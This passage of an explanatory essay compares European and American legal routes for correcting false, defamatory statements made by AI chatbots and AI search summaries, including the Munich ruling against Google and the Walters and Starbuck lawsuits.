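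The main dispute is over what counts as a correction. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it, which would also block other information about the person. The group argues that technical difficulty does not excuse a company from complying with the law. Blocking would stop the false date from spreading but would not supply the right one.

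The right belongs to people, not companies, so the publishers who sued Google in Munich had to rely on reputation law. The judgment, LG München I (2026), gives an unusually detailed timeline. On January 20, 2026, the false summary appeared in a search for the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar summary still appeared on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

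The false text disappeared sometime before the judgment on May 28. The new summary warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. The warning was more useful than a silent edit because someone who had seen the first version could learn what was wrong with it.

Google argued that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation and that customers had posted similar grievances about the publisher online. It also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms, and that Google could have compared its summary with those pages. The publishers could not have sued the linked sites instead, because those sites had never made the connection. Google also pointed out that the text was gone, but the court answered that Google's system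 might produce it again and that Google had given no binding promise to prevent this.

The publishers won only in part. The court refused to ban a claim that they worked with a debt collector, because they had not shown it to be false. It also suggested that a duty to check a summary might begin only with a complaint, but did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the summary is. That duty probably does matter more for the speed of corrections, since the publishers were still waiting for a proper answer three weeks after their first letter.

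Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view, holding that users understand AI summaries as summaries of other websites and declining to treat them as Google's own commercial statements. Grünecker finds this view closer to how AI search works. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not settle who is responsible for a false accusation. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

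American claimants usually have to prove that the company was at fault. In June 2023 Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It cited ChatGPT's warnings about errors and noted that the journalist had not believed the claim. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had suffered any harm.

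The courts in Georgia and Munich thus disagreed about how much it matters that users know AI can be wrong. The experiments by Spearing and colleagues support the Munich view, because a general disclaimer did not reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. But the experiments measured how people reason, while a court may ask what a reasonable reader ought to believe.

A second American case is still open. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false statements by its AI tools. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost its bid to end the case. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory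 for proving this, which relies on statements the chatbot allegedly produced that incriminate Google. Such statements would be weak evidence, because a model can invent an account of its own design as easily as a quotation. Complaints that the company had received and ignored would be stronger evidence, which gives companies a reason to act on complaints quickly.

| Legal route | Time | Outcome |
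|---|---|---|
| GDPR request for correction | One month, or up to three | Company must respond |
| Munich publishers against Google | 115 days from complaint to judgment | Ban on repeating most of the claims, appeal announced |
| Starbuck against Google | About nine months until Google's bid to end the case failed | Undecided |
| Walters against OpenAI | Almost two years | OpenAI won |

Even the fastest of these routes is slow compared with a Community Note, and Ashley MacIsaac's suit against Google ended after more than five months without a ruling. The Munich order also does little to help corrections reach readers. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the banned claims, but it doesn't have to notify anyone who read them. The law may speed up corrections mainly by leading companies to answer complaints sooner to avoid being sued.

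Liability could also lead companies to withdraw products. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) argues that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany if higher courts uphold the ruling. A chatbot company has no ordinary search results to fall back on, so it might leave the country. As a less drastic step, companies could stop answering questions about whether a named person or business is dishonest, but people would then lose some accurate warnings along with the false ones.
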